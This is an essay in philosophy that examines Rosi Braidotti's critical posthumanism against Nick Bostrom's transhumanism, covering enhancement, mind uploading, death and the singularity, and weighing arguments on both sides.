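# Rosi Braidotti's critique of transhumanism, human enhancement and the singularity

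## What Braidotti and the transhumanists each mean by "posthuman"

Rosi Braidotti, a feminist philosopher at Utrecht University, argues that humans are already "posthuman". Transhumanists use the word for something they hope to become. They believe that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of health, intellect and lifespan. They want to do this through human enhancement, which uses drugs, genetic changes, implants or software to raise a person's capacities above the normal range rather than to cure an illness. Two of the best-known transhumanists are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity, a predicted point after which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the future.

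Braidotti rejects the transhumanists' programme. She objects that it perfects the free, self-owning individual whom liberal humanism takes as the model of the human, that it tries to escape the body, and that it serves capital while leaving inequality in place. As a critical posthumanist, she rejects both "Man" as the universal model of the human and the supremacy of the human species.

Her training explains much of this. In *Posthuman, All Too Human*, her Tanner Lectures at Yale, Braidotti (2017) traced her approach to Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Luce Irigaray, who taught her in Paris. Foucault had described "Man", the rational being at the centre of the humanities, as a recent invention that might disappear. Irigaray held that the supposedly neutral subject of Western philosophy is a man. From Deleuze, Braidotti took a reading of the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza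 and a habit of asking what a thing is becoming before asking what it is. She learned from feminism that anyone who speaks about humanity speaks from a particular position and should acknowledge it. She became Utrecht's founding professor of women's studies in 1988, then led the Netherlands Research School of Women's Studies from 1995 to 2005 and the university's Centre for the Humanities from 2005 to 2016.

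### Two definitions

Bostrom set out his definition in the essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who has no new technology to help. Bostrom counts three general central capacities:

- healthspan, the ability to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
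- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also the faculties with which people understand such things as music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the ability to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

For Bostrom, a single capacity beyond the human range is enough to make someone posthuman. Someone who lived for three hundred years in full vigour, with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods, would qualify. He argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. He therefore uses the word for a condition that individuals might reach one day but that no human has reached yet.

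Braidotti told her Yale audience that the posthuman is "our historical condition, and not some future dystopia". She defined it there as the meeting of two lines of thought, posthumanism and post-anthropocentrism. In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2019) kept this definition and called the meeting the "posthuman convergence".

Posthumanism, in this scheme, is the criticism of the Western "man of reason" as the measure of all things. Braidotti argues that "human" has never been a neutral word, because it has always been used to separate people with full rights from those without. Her examples go back to the French Revolution. Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791, protested that the new universal ideals did nothing for women, and was guillotined. The Haitian Revolution also began in 1791. Its leader, Toussaint L'Ouverture, tried to apply the principle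 of equality to slaves in the colonies, and the French stopped him by force.

Post-anthropocentrism rejects a hierarchy of species with humans at the top. It has a different history from posthumanism, in environmental thought, animal studies and the study of science and technology, and a person can hold one view without the other. Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) uses the market as an example. Biotechnology companies profit from seeds, cells, animals and people alike, so in practice they have stopped treating the human species as special. This makes the economy post-anthropocentric but not posthumanist, since the old inequalities among people persist.

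Braidotti therefore does not use "posthuman" as a compliment. One of the cases that open her book is the death of Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011. Before rebels caught and killed the Libyan leader, French jets and an American Predator drone had bombed his convoy. The drone flew from a base in Sicily, and its controllers sat outside Las Vegas. Braidotti asks whether the man at the controls still counts as a pilot. She considers the event posthuman because so much technology separates the person who acts from the person who dies. Bostrom's definition does not cover it, since nobody involved has an extended healthspan or an enhanced memory.

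Two athletes from the end of the same book show the difference more sharply. Braidotti was finishing the manuscript during the 2012 London Olympics, when Usain Bolt ran the 100 metres in 9.63 seconds and Oscar Pistorius, running on carbon-fibre legs, became the first double amputee to compete at the Games. Neither man is posthuman by Bostrom's test. Bolt needed no new technology, so his time is within what current humans can attain. Pistorius won no medal, and sprinting is at most a small part of healthspan. Braidotti calls Pistorius the first enhanced human to hold his own against runners with natural legs, and she treats both men as signs that the idea of what a human body can do is shifting. On her account, everyone alive now shares the posthuman condition, so neither man has to pass a test to qualify.

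Braidotti's claim that "we are already posthuman" and Bostrom's that "nobody is posthuman yet" can therefore both be true. Treating her claim as a refutation of his confuses two meanings of the word. Their real disagreement is about what people should want to become.

Braidotti's definition is also weaker than Bostrom's in one respect, because it describes a whole period and it is hard to say what would count against it. With his, one can decide, at least in principle, whether a particular person is posthuman. Susen (2021), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, which covers her work as a whole, treats the "posthuman condition" as a thesis that raises both theoretical and empirical questions. At Yale, Braidotti said that the present shows people what they are leaving behind and already contains the beginnings of what they will turn into, and she spoke of a posthuman "we" that people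 still have to build. So she sometimes uses "posthuman" to describe how things stand and sometimes to recommend a way to live, and a reader can accept the description without the recommendation.

### Monism, zoe and the relational subject

The recommendation rests on a few ideas that Braidotti uses constantly and seldom stops to explain.

Monism, which Braidotti takes from Spinoza, is the doctrine that mind and body, nature and culture, are all one matter. It is usually contrasted with the view of René Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from the physical body. Braidotti's example is the burger that Maastricht University produced in 2013 by growing stem cells from real meat in a laboratory with calf serum. The first one cost $325,000; by the time of the lectures the price had dropped to just over $11. Someone who keeps nature and culture apart has to call the burger either natural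 or artificial. A monist can answer that the cells, the laboratory, the money and the appetite all belong to one process, and that the burger only makes obvious what was already true of farming.

Braidotti adds that matter is "intelligent and self-organizing". She means partly that living things carry codes and build themselves without an outside designer, which is ordinary biology. But she also holds that thinking takes place across all living matter and in self-organising technological networks, with human beings as one case among others, and many readers will not want to go that far. Her claim relies on a broad definition of thinking, which includes the capacity to affect other things and be affected by them. A forest thinks in that sense, but the definition does not settle whether it thinks in the sense that most philosophers care about.

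Zoe is Braidotti's word for life in general, including non-human life. She contrasts it with bios, the life that Western thought has traditionally reserved for humans. Her favourite example is Dolly, the cloned sheep, whom she calls "my sister", while the older view treats Dolly as laboratory equipment, a means to human medicine or profit. She speaks similarly of the oncomouse, a mouse that scientists engineered to develop cancer. For Braidotti, the same force of life runs through the sheep, the mouse and the scientist, and none of them owns it. This kinship is not entirely comforting, since zoe also includes viruses and death, and Braidotti describes it as an impersonal force that moves us without our consent.

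Braidotti derives from it a "zoe-centred egalitarianism", the refusal to rank species. By 2017 she had extended the phrase to cover the earth and technology. It is unclear what this equality requires when interests conflict, as they do whenever a doctor prescribes an antibiotic. Braidotti says that organisms differ in intelligence and ability, and that she does not want simply to give every species human rights. These qualifications rule out the crudest reading of her position, but they don't provide a rule for resolving such conflicts.

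With these ideas in place, Braidotti treats the person as a relational subject, formed and continually re-formed by relations with other people, animals, places and machines. In the liberal view, by contrast, individuals exist and own themselves before they choose to enter into relations. At Yale she showed an image of greenhouses at El Ejido in southern Spain. They look like a moon station, she remarked, but unregistered migrants pick most of the crop. Someone who eats a tomato grown there depends, without seeing them, on plants, water, plastic and a worker whom the authorities do not recognise.

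The example also shows why Braidotti does not think relation makes everyone alike. Her refrain in the lectures is "We are in this together but we are not one and the same". The diner and the picker belong to one system but live very different lives. A relational subject still has a body and a location and still has to answer for what it does, and Braidotti builds her ethics on this. In her affirmative ethics, acts are good if they increase the power of beings to relate to others and act together, and whatever blocks that power, such as humiliation or resentment, is bad. Unlike Bostrom's three capacities, which could in principle be assessed in a single being alone, Braidotti's measure applies only to beings in relation to others.

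### Where Braidotti writes about transhumanism

*The Posthuman* contains no sustained argument with Bostrom or Kurzweil. Braidotti's remarks on transhumanism are brief and scattered through some two hundred pages, and the index lists the word at two places but omits at least two more. In the introduction she mentions "new age visions of trans-humanism" in passing, next to business talk about robotics and prosthetics. In the second chapter, where she discusses people and machines, she dismisses the "trans-humanist fantasy of escape" from the body in half a sentence. On the last page she speaks of a "trans-humanist delirium". All of these remarks are about transhumanism in general and name no individual transhumanist.

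Braidotti mentions Bostrom once, in brackets. She attributes a "trans-humanist faith" in enhancement to the American literary theorist Cary Wolfe and cites Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism. The citation is odd because in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), the book she has in mind, Wolfe calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism and sets his own project against it. Her references do not include Bostrom's 2008 definition of the posthuman. Kurzweil appears in neither the references nor the index, and the index has no entry for the singularity or the Future of Humanity Institute.

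Braidotti says even less about transhumanism in her Yale lectures of 2017, where she never uses the word and names neither man. She mentions enhancement as a programme in only one clause, saying that some people respond to the posthuman condition by returning to a universal humanism "coupled with forms of enhancement". The adversaries she does name are Jürgen Habermas, Francis Fukuyama and others who worry about what technology is doing to the human, and she describes their concern as close to moral panic. She names the same two in the corresponding passage of the 2013 book, where she also calls herself "rather technophilic", so her hostility to transhumanism does not come from a dislike of technology.

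Two years later, Braidotti published *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), which has chapters on the posthuman condition, posthuman subjects, the production of knowledge and affirmative ethics. None of its seven chapter titles mentions transhumanism or enhancement. The publisher describes the book as a response to both scientific advance and climate devastation, and repeats the claim that the human was never a neutral category.

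In *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), Braidotti discusses transhumanism under its own heading, "The Transhumanist Delusion". The section is in the second chapter, after a discussion of neoliberal feminism and directly after one on socialist feminism and the mutations of capitalism.

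## The objection that enhancement perfects the liberal individual

In *Posthuman Feminism*, Braidotti complains that transhumanists still live inside the humanist tradition. Part of her evidence is their own symbol, H+, which stands for "Humanity Plus". The Spanish philosopher Luisa Posada Kubissa (2024), in *Transhumanismo, posthumanismo y feminismo. Rosi Braidotti y lo posthumano*, quotes the passage, together with Braidotti's label for the political and economic project behind it, "hyper-techno-individualism". Most of the reasoning that supports the complaint is in *The Posthuman*, though Braidotti leaves it in pieces there. Put together, it has four steps:

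1. The "Man" of humanism is one particular kind of person, and people have used him as a standard for ranking everyone else.
2. The standard includes the belief that Man can and should perfect himself.
3. Enhancement takes the qualities that the standard prizes and raises them.
4. Enhancement therefore changes human bodies and leaves the idea of the human as it was.

### From Vitruvian Man to the enhanced human

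Braidotti's emblem of this ideal is Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, the naked figure whose outstretched limbs touch a circle and a square. He is male, white, European, handsome and able-bodied, and she wonders what he has in common with the average member of the species. She argues that he serves as a standard of "Sameness" by which societies measure people and assign them a place. Women, colonised peoples, animals and the earth differ from him and so, in her account, come to count for less. She grants that such a convention isn't bad in itself, but says it is "highly regulatory" and so lends itself to exclusion.

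The idea of perfectibility links humanism to enhancement. In Braidotti's account, humanists did more than describe Man. They credited human beings with an almost boundless capacity to improve themselves, individually and collectively, and liberals came to understand improvement as growth in autonomy and self-determination. On this reading, once humanists had the tools, they would propose a programme in which free individuals choose to upgrade themselves.

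Braidotti's book includes a picture of a robot in the pose of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, and she remarks that the figure "has gone cybernetic". She is writing there about cyborgs in general, among whom she counts jet pilots, film stars and the underpaid workers who keep the digital economy running. Critics could use the remark against transhumanists such as Bostrom, to argue that enhancement changes the body while keeping the humanist ideal, but this would extend what she wrote.

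This extension needs an argument, because nothing about a longer memory is male or European. Posada Kubissa supplies part of one when she points out that "better" is a relative word. People differ in what they need and like, and more of a thing is not always an improvement. Anyone who wants to enhance human capacities has to choose which ones, and a list that features vigour and reasoning does resemble the strengths of Vitruvian Man. However, Bostrom's list also includes humour, music and responding appropriately to other people, and it is hard to think of a culture whose members prefer illness and a poor memory. The resemblance is a reason to ask who drew up the list, but it doesn't show that the list ranks some people above others.

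### Three strands and a formula

Braidotti sorts posthuman thought into three strands, and in 2013 she placed no transhumanists in any of them. The strand she calls reactive consists of liberals such as the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who responds to the effects of global markets and technology on people by reaffirming universal humanist values. Analytic posthumanism comes from science and technology studies, whose practitioners examine how new technologies work and how far they have altered human life, but seldom ask what sort of subject results. Critical posthumanism is Braidotti's own attempt to build a new account of the subject from the anti-humanist philosophy she learned in Paris.

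Her examples of analytic posthumanism in that book, none of them transhumanists, are the sociologist Nikolas Rose, the team of Franklin, Lury and Stacey, and the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek. Rose studies new kinds of citizenship that people form around their biology. Franklin and colleagues use the word "panhumanity" for a global sense of connection, which Braidotti thinks rests largely on shared fear of catastrophe. Verbeek argues that technologies "contribute actively to how humans do ethics".

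Six years later, in *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti described the dominant practice of techno-science as "analytically post-humanist, but normatively neo-humanist". Such researchers analyze people as mixtures of genes, devices, data and institutions, but when they say what people ought to do, they address a single responsible person. In her example, from health, someone who wears a device that counts steps and heartbeats is part of a large technical system, yet is advised to manage their own lifestyle, which leaves out questions of power and social justice. Besides Rose and Verbeek, she listed the primatologist Frans de Waal and the sociologist Manuel Castells, but still no transhumanists.

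The formula's norm fits Bostrom's position well. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that transhumanists want enhancement technologies to be widely available and individuals to have "broad discretion" over which ones they apply to themselves.

Bostrom's view of human nature is closer to the post-humanist analysis than one might expect. In a passage that appears in First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, he writes that what we are depends on "our technological and social context" as well as our DNA, and that human nature is dynamic and partly of our own making. This is close to Braidotti's refusal to separate nature from culture, but the two draw different conclusions. Bostrom reasons that if humans are matter and obey the ordinary laws of physics, people should in principle be able to manipulate human nature as they manipulate external objects. Braidotti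 holds that matter organises itself and that the person doing the manipulating is made of the same matter.

Yet the formula is much weaker against Bostrom. Braidotti calls Rose and Verbeek's position "internally incoherent" because they dissolve the individual in their descriptions and then bring it back to bear the responsibility. Bostrom never dissolves the individual, and a changeable body is compatible with a person who is free to change it. Braidotti also faults science and technology studies for political neutrality, but Bostrom openly recommends enhancement. Posada Kubissa suggests that the analytic strand is close to technological transhumanism and that Braidotti avoids saying so. Both are interested in what technology does to people, but only the transhumanists have a programme.

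### Whose capacities are they?

Bostrom's three capacities are a more direct test of the charge of individualism. One of them, healthspan, is a property of a single person's body. Clean water, vaccines and other people's care help to produce it, but a doctor can assess it by examining that person alone.

Cognition is a less clear case, because memory and attention are easy to ascribe to one person, but getting a joke takes a language and shared habits that nobody could supply alone. A person with an enhanced sense of humour would still depend on other people. Emotion involves others by definition, since Bostrom includes in it the ability to respond fittingly to other people. The capacity still belongs to one person, just as the ability to play duets belongs to each of two pianists. All three capacities are therefore properties of a single person, as the objection requires, although a hermit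 could not exercise all of them fully.

Braidotti's alternative is closer to Bostrom's position than her rhetoric suggests. In 2019 she defined subjectivity as a "structural relational capacity", meaning the degree of power that "any one entity" has to extend towards others. This too is a capacity that a single entity has. If a drug made someone markedly better at understanding strangers, Bostrom would count it as a gain, and Braidotti apparently should too. They would disagree about a vigorous three-hundred-year-old who passed Bostrom's test but had no more to do with others than before, because by Braidotti's measure nothing important would have changed.

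### A description that transhumanists accept

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) openly acknowledges that transhumanism "has roots in rational humanism". The line he traces includes the *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) by the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, in which God tells man to be "the free and proud shaper of your own being". It also includes Francis Bacon's plan to master nature for human benefit and Immanuel Kant's motto that people should have the courage to use their own understanding. Bostrom thinks transhumanism probably has at least as much in common with the English liberal J. S. Mill as with Friedrich Nietzsche and his "overman", because of its Enlightenment roots, its emphasis on individual liberties and its concern for the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings.

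He also describes transhumanism as "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment" in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, from the movement's main organisation, Humanity+, explains that writing the name as "trans-humanism" stresses these same roots. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work closer to Braidotti's position, also reports that transhumanists usually name Enlightenment humanism as their precursor.

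Bostrom does revise the tradition. The sociologists Carrigan and Porpora (2021) note in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism* that he drops the assumption that the human condition will remain "essentially unalterable". But Pico also described man as having no ready-made form, so even this departure has a humanist precedent.

A larger departure concerns rank. Bostrom says that dignity consists in what we are and what we could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin", and he regards human and posthuman dignity as compatible. This rules out ranking by birth, which is much of what Braidotti holds against "Man". It may not rule out ranking by ability, and she also objects to the ideal of ability in Leonardo's figure.

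On the whole, then, Braidotti describes Bostrom correctly and he accepts the description. It counts against him only if humanism itself is at fault.

### The case against humanism

Braidotti's case is mainly historical. She quotes the literary scholar Tony Davies, who holds that every humanism so far has been imperial, and she argues that European humanists mistook the outlook of one continent for universal reason and so helped to justify its empires. People who accept this history disagree about whether it condemns humanism. Braidotti reports that the anti-colonial thinker Frantz Fanon wanted to rescue humanism from the Europeans who had misused it. Paul Gilroy, a theorist of race, sees colonialism and fascism as betrayals of the Enlightenment. The critic Edward Said thought it possible to criticise humanism in the name of humanism.

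She also points out that fascists rejected humanist principles. Her book opens with Pekka-Eric Auvinen, an eighteen-year-old who killed eight people at a Finnish school in 2007 after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". Killers have used both humanism and contempt for humanity to justify their actions, so we cannot conclude from the history alone that humanism is the cause.

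Braidotti moves from humanism's history to a fault in humanism itself by arguing that she cannot separate its good parts from its bad ones. Individualism "breeds egotism", self-determination "can turn to arrogance and domination", and science has its own dogmas. But "can turn to" describes a risk, which is a reason for care. And if the parts are inseparable, anyone who rejects individualism also loses the good that came with it. Braidotti recognises this, since she names freedom as her favourite humanist ideal, counts emancipation among the tradition's most valuable parts, and writes that her criticism is not a complete rejection.

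Susen doubts that Braidotti can reconcile the humanist belief that all people share certain traits, such as reason, language and moral agency, with a philosophy that treats this belief as an anthropocentric illusion. The difficulty is real, because those shared traits are a common reason for thinking that people deserve equal treatment. Braidotti's alternative reason, that everyone belongs to one living matter, applies to viruses as well.

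ArtReview's *Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer?*, a review of *Posthuman Feminism*, complains more bluntly that Braidotti assumes, with little argument, that Eurocentrism is bad, that the Enlightenment was a cover for barbarism and that "Man" means "white man". That complaint would be unfair to *The Posthuman*, where she presents the views of Fanon, Gilroy and Said.

The reviewer does find a weak spot, however. Braidotti concedes that queer and trans theories, because they rely on technology to perfect embodied selves, come "paradoxically closer to the Enlightenment project". The reviewer asks which Enlightenment she wants, and whether picking a favourite isn't an exercise of liberal choice. The remark about choice proves little, since relational subjects make choices too. The concession matters more, because a trans person who seeks hormones and a transhumanist who seeks a better memory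 can both appeal to a person's say over their own body. Braidotti has to explain why she welcomes one and calls the other a delusion. She could answer that the standard of "Man" has excluded trans people, while memory enhancement gives people more of what the standard already rewards. That is a good answer, but it concerns power and doesn't challenge the individual's right to choose.

### What justice and accountability require

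The same reviewer wonders what happens when we give up on the individual, and jokes about the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. Posada Kubissa raises a more serious objection, about surrogacy. Braidotti includes it among the reproductive practices that an affirmative, relational ethics helps us understand, and she welcomes how these technologies politicise and "queer" the reproductive body. Posada Kubissa replies that many feminists regard surrogacy as the exploitation of women, and that Braidotti's apparently neutral description ends up endorsing it. Whether or not the charge of exploitation is right, it concerns a particular woman and what other people do with her body, so an ethics that starts from a network of relations must eventually consider her as an individual.

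Braidotti wants feminism to speak for women, LGBTQ+ people, colonised and indigenous peoples, and others. Posada Kubissa's larger worry is that this will dissolve any collective subject with a definite programme of emancipation, and she notes that the feminisation of poverty has already dropped off the agenda. Her argument defends women as a political group, so it gives the liberal individual little direct support.

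Susen objects that Braidotti stretches the word "subject" too far. He argues that if it covers animals, plants and computer networks, it is too broad to pick out anything in particular. In his view, any account of moral agency must also include distinctively human faculties. He calls the term "relational ethics" redundant, since all ethics concerns relations. Liberals can agree with this last point, because a right is a claim on other people.

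Braidotti still keeps a subject. She criticises science and technology studies for leaving it out, because she argues that norms, communities and government all require one. Carrigan and Porpora consider this the most compelling part of her account. They write as critical realists, who hold that people and social structures have real powers of their own, regardless of what anyone thinks. Braidotti's subject can detach itself from inherited patterns of power, and they equate this with what the sociologist Margaret Archer calls reflexivity, a person's capacity "to do and be otherwise".

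Carrigan and Porpora are less impressed by the affirmative ethics Braidotti builds on this capacity. They find it mainly rhetorical, because she does not specify the conditions under which people could use the capacity. For instance, she favours legal personhood for non-humans such as rivers and forests. Carrigan and Porpora imagine a firm using its robots' legal status to protect itself from lawsuits over mass redundancies, and they add that corporations have long had legal personhood. They also object to her claim in *Posthuman Knowledge* that apportioning blame is "not only ineffectual but also unjust", for which she offers no argument. The claim is hard to reconcile with her demand that Europeans answer for colonialism. She might separate accountability from blame, as people do when they repair a harm without asking who was guilty, but someone would still have to repair it.

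Braidotti's own discussion of autonomous weapons illustrates the problem. She considers a drone that has to decide whether to fire on a house where a target is hiding among civilians, and she draws on a June 2012 article in *The Economist*. The magazine proposed rules to settle whether the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer or the operator is at fault when a machine goes wrong, with detailed logs as evidence. Braidotti likes the article because it does not treat an individual human self as the deciding factor, and she calls the situation an "assemblage" of human and non-human actors. But if the rules work, an inquiry that starts with the assemblage will still find a particular party at fault, even if that party is a company.

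Braidotti's appeals to justice and accountability therefore need individuals, but only in the modest sense of particular beings who can suffer a wrong or answer for one. Her definition of the subject as relational "but still grounded and accountable" keeps individuals in this sense without the self-owning individual of liberal humanism. Her remaining objection to Bostrom concerns self-ownership, and one of his proposals supports it. He would let adults choose enhancements for themselves, and would normally let parents choose them for their children-to-be. Such a child would not be the free shaper of its own being that Pico described, because other people would have settled part of its memory or temperament before it could choose anything. Braidotti's account of how a person comes about fits this child better than Pico's does.

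## The objection that transhumanism tries to escape the body

People who think of their bodies as something they own can easily imagine exchanging them. Some transhumanists hope to do this by uploading. A machine would scan a brain finely enough to record whatever makes up the person's mind, and a computer would then run the recording. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one version in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon simulates each layer of a conscious patient's brain before removing it. At the end the skull is empty, and Moravec supposes that the patient is thinking inside the computer.

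Braidotti calls this sort of hope a "fantasy of escape from the finite materiality of the enfleshed self". She gives her reasons across the second and third chapters of *The Posthuman*.

### Why a self could not leave its body

Braidotti's objection begins with monism, the view that mind and body are one matter. If so, the brain is part of a living body that survives only by constantly taking in and transforming what surrounds it, and there is no separate thinking thing for a surgeon to lift out of the skull. Braidotti describes a self as the effect of encounters, feelings and desires that "one is not in charge of", and says we call the result a self "out of laziness and habit".

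On this view, a brain scan records one part of a process at one moment. If the surgeon operates on a cellist, the scan might preserve her knowledge of the repertoire, but her playing also depends on her hands, her breathing, the instrument and the people she plays with. If all of that is part of who she is, the program in the computer is something new that has her memories.

Braidotti concludes that the escape is impossible and that it is bad to wish for it, because the wish expresses "contempt for the flesh". She seldom separates these claims, but they need different support, because whether the escape is possible doesn't determine whether it is bad to wish for it.

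The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had made a similar case in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She traced the idea of uploading to engineers and scientists of the 1940s and 1950s, who treated information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. Their theories of feedback and control explained both thermostats and people, as the philosopher David Roden recounts in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010). This made it easy to regard a person as a pattern too. Hayles answered that information always needs a material carrier and that the carrier matters.

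Hayles also thought that the self who hopes to survive uploading is the old autonomous individual, an idea that only ever suited people with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. Braidotti quotes her warning against the "grafting of the posthuman onto a liberal humanist view of the self". Roden (2018) writes in *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus* that Hayles and the critic Neil Badmington regard uploading as a symptom of "hyperhumanism", since it revives Descartes's picture of a mind that does not depend on matter.

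### The dragon and the time-share

The two sides disagree most clearly about death. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2002) represents death as a dragon that rules a planet and demands thousands of people to eat every evening. After centuries of failure, the people have stopped fighting the dragon and learned to organize the delivery of victims. Engineers eventually build a missile that can kill it.

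The dragon stands for ageing. In the moral, which Posada Kubissa quotes, Bostrom argues that the people in the story have obvious and compelling reasons to get rid of the dragon, that our situation with ageing is ethically the same, and that we therefore have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He grants that it made sense to accept ageing and aim for peace of mind while nobody could do anything about it. But in a passage that appears in 33rd Square's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2013), he writes that stories that encourage acceptance have become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action" now that scientists can identify promising lines of research.

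A character in Bostrom's fable makes the case for acceptance. Singularity Weblog's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant [by Nick Bostrom]* quotes the character's claim that human nature is "truly and nobly fulfilled only by being eaten", which Bostrom means to sound absurd. Yet Braidotti writes that "it is our nature to die", and that people truly yearn to disappear into the larger flow of life.

Braidotti argues that life, in the sense of zoe, passes through individuals and belongs to none of them. She says "we do not own it; we just inhabit it", and compares it to a time-share. She takes from Deleuze a distinction between personal death, which ends an ego, and impersonal death, by which she means roughly the passing of everything that lives. In her view, impersonal death is already "behind us", because knowing that our time is short has shaped our plans and attachments from the start. She thinks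 someone who accepts this can live more intensely and try to die in their own way.

Braidotti does not think that death gives life its meaning. She criticises the followers of Martin Heidegger for treating mortality as the defining feature of human consciousness, and finds recent philosophy's preoccupation with death gloomy. In the same chapter she protests against deaths from poverty, famine and war. She also admits some regret about her own death, remarking that it is "too bad" that the process requires suppressing what is nearest and dearest to her, namely herself.

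None of this is a reason to refuse a treatment for ageing. If life is like a time-share, we don't own it, but we may still repair our bodies and try to live longer. We might have a duty to make way for others, and Braidotti does speak of a responsibility to pass on a liveable world to future generations, but she doesn't develop this into an argument against longer lives.

The difference between ageing and the dragon in Bostrom's analogy might seem to support Braidotti's account, but it doesn't defeat the analogy. A dragon attacks from outside, and when it dies its victims are the same people as before. Ageing takes place in the cells that keep a person alive, so ending it requires altering the body itself. But a tumour also consists of the patient's own cells, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to leave it alone. Ending ageing would also fall short of escape, since someone who never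 aged could still drown. Braidotti's advice about living with death would be as useful to that person as to anyone else, and Bostrom could accept it and still fund research on ageing.

### Enhancement that keeps the body

Most transhumanist proposals leave people with a body. Bostrom's extended healthspan is a property of a body. Roden mentions modafinil, a drug people take to improve learning and working memory, and the magnetic stimulation of brain tissue. Posada Kubissa describes the hope for tiny robots in the bloodstream that would find and destroy cancer cells. Braidotti nonetheless writes that practices of enhancement deny the bodily site of subjectivity, and she puts them in the same sentence as fantasies of technological transcendence. This is unfair to a man who takes a drug to keep his arteries clear, because he is looking after his body. The charge of contempt for the body applies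 to uploading and to little else that transhumanists propose.

Braidotti does not object to mixing bodies with machines. She proposes "becoming-machine", a term from Deleuze and his co-author, the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. She has in mind the "bachelor machines" of the Surrealists, and wants a playful relationship with technology that frees the body from the demand to be productive. Suppose an employee takes modafinil to get through a second shift, and a composer wires her pulse to a synthesiser to find out what it sounds like. Both have altered themselves with technology, but the employee did it to be more efficient, and becoming-machine is meant to get away from efficiency. The two cases differ in their purpose, so anyone who objects to enhancement on these grounds must be objecting to what people want it for.

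### Could a material mind change its material?

The argument against uploading itself depends on the premise that a self cannot be separated from its body. Functionalists deny this because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and withdraw, whether neurons or silicon chips produce it. If functionalists are right, a computer with the same organisation as the cellist's brain would have a mind like hers. Braidotti's appeal to embodiment assumes that functionalism is false, so it will not persuade a functionalist.

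Her emphasis on relations may even help the transhumanists. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whom Roden quotes, argue that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job we would call thinking inside the head. Roden's example is a person who writes the steps of a long calculation on paper. This fits Braidotti's "extended" self, which spreads into its tools and surroundings. But the paper counts as part of the mind only because of what it does, which is the functionalist's criterion.

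A functionalist could also imagine the uploaded cellist with an artificial body, a cello and her old friends. Braidotti would then find it hard to say what was missing. She holds that a self coheres through its acts, its interactions with others and "the powers of remembrance, or continuity in time", and the new cellist would appear to have all of these.

A more familiar difficulty with uploading is that the surgeon could run the recording twice. Both programs would have the cellist's memories, but they cannot both be her. So even if functionalists are right about minds, an upload might be a successor to the cellist, who would have died during the operation. This should worry anyone who hopes to live for ever, though it should worry Braidotti less because she doesn't believe that anyone owns a self.

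Monism doesn't rule out uploading either. Computers are as material as brains, and an uploaded mind would need chips, cooling and electricity. It would still depend on a finite material thing, so the charge of Cartesian dualism is hard to sustain. Braidotti herself narrows the gap between organisms and machines. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things "autopoietic", meaning that they organise and maintain themselves. Varela reserved the word for organisms, but Guattari extended it to machines, and Braidotti follows him. She describes machines as "both intelligent and generative" and says they develop through generations of their own.

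In her Yale lectures, Braidotti attributed thinking to technological networks and also said that the powers of different beings depend on "what stuff they are actually made of". She could therefore argue that silicon cannot do what flesh does, but she would have to name the difference, and a doctrine about the unity of matter does not identify it. Hayles has moved towards studying several kinds of mind together. She told Damiani, in *When We Became Posthuman*, that her book *Bacteria to AI* tries to rethink human cognition in relation to nonhuman and synthetic forms. People who insist on the importance of bodies can therefore take machine cognition seriously, even if they doubt that a particular person could survive being moved into a machine.

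### The singularity without a destination

The singularity does not require anyone to leave their body. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

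Whether this produces a sudden break depends on the pace. If the first redesign takes twelve months and each new system completes the next one in half the time, the redesigns take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them will fit into 24 months. If every redesign takes twelve months, capability may still grow quickly, but the redesigns don't get closer together. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress slows even though the designers keep getting cleverer.

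The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this break in 1993. As Roden explains, Vinge left open whether it would come about through a machine, biological changes to human beings or links between people and computers, or by accident in a large network. He did not try to predict what would follow. He compared it to the rise of humankind, and thought we could no more expect to understand the new minds than a rat could understand justice, number theory or public transport. Kurzweil, by contrast, put the date at 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and divided the history of the universe into six epochs, the last being the one in which the universe "wakes up".

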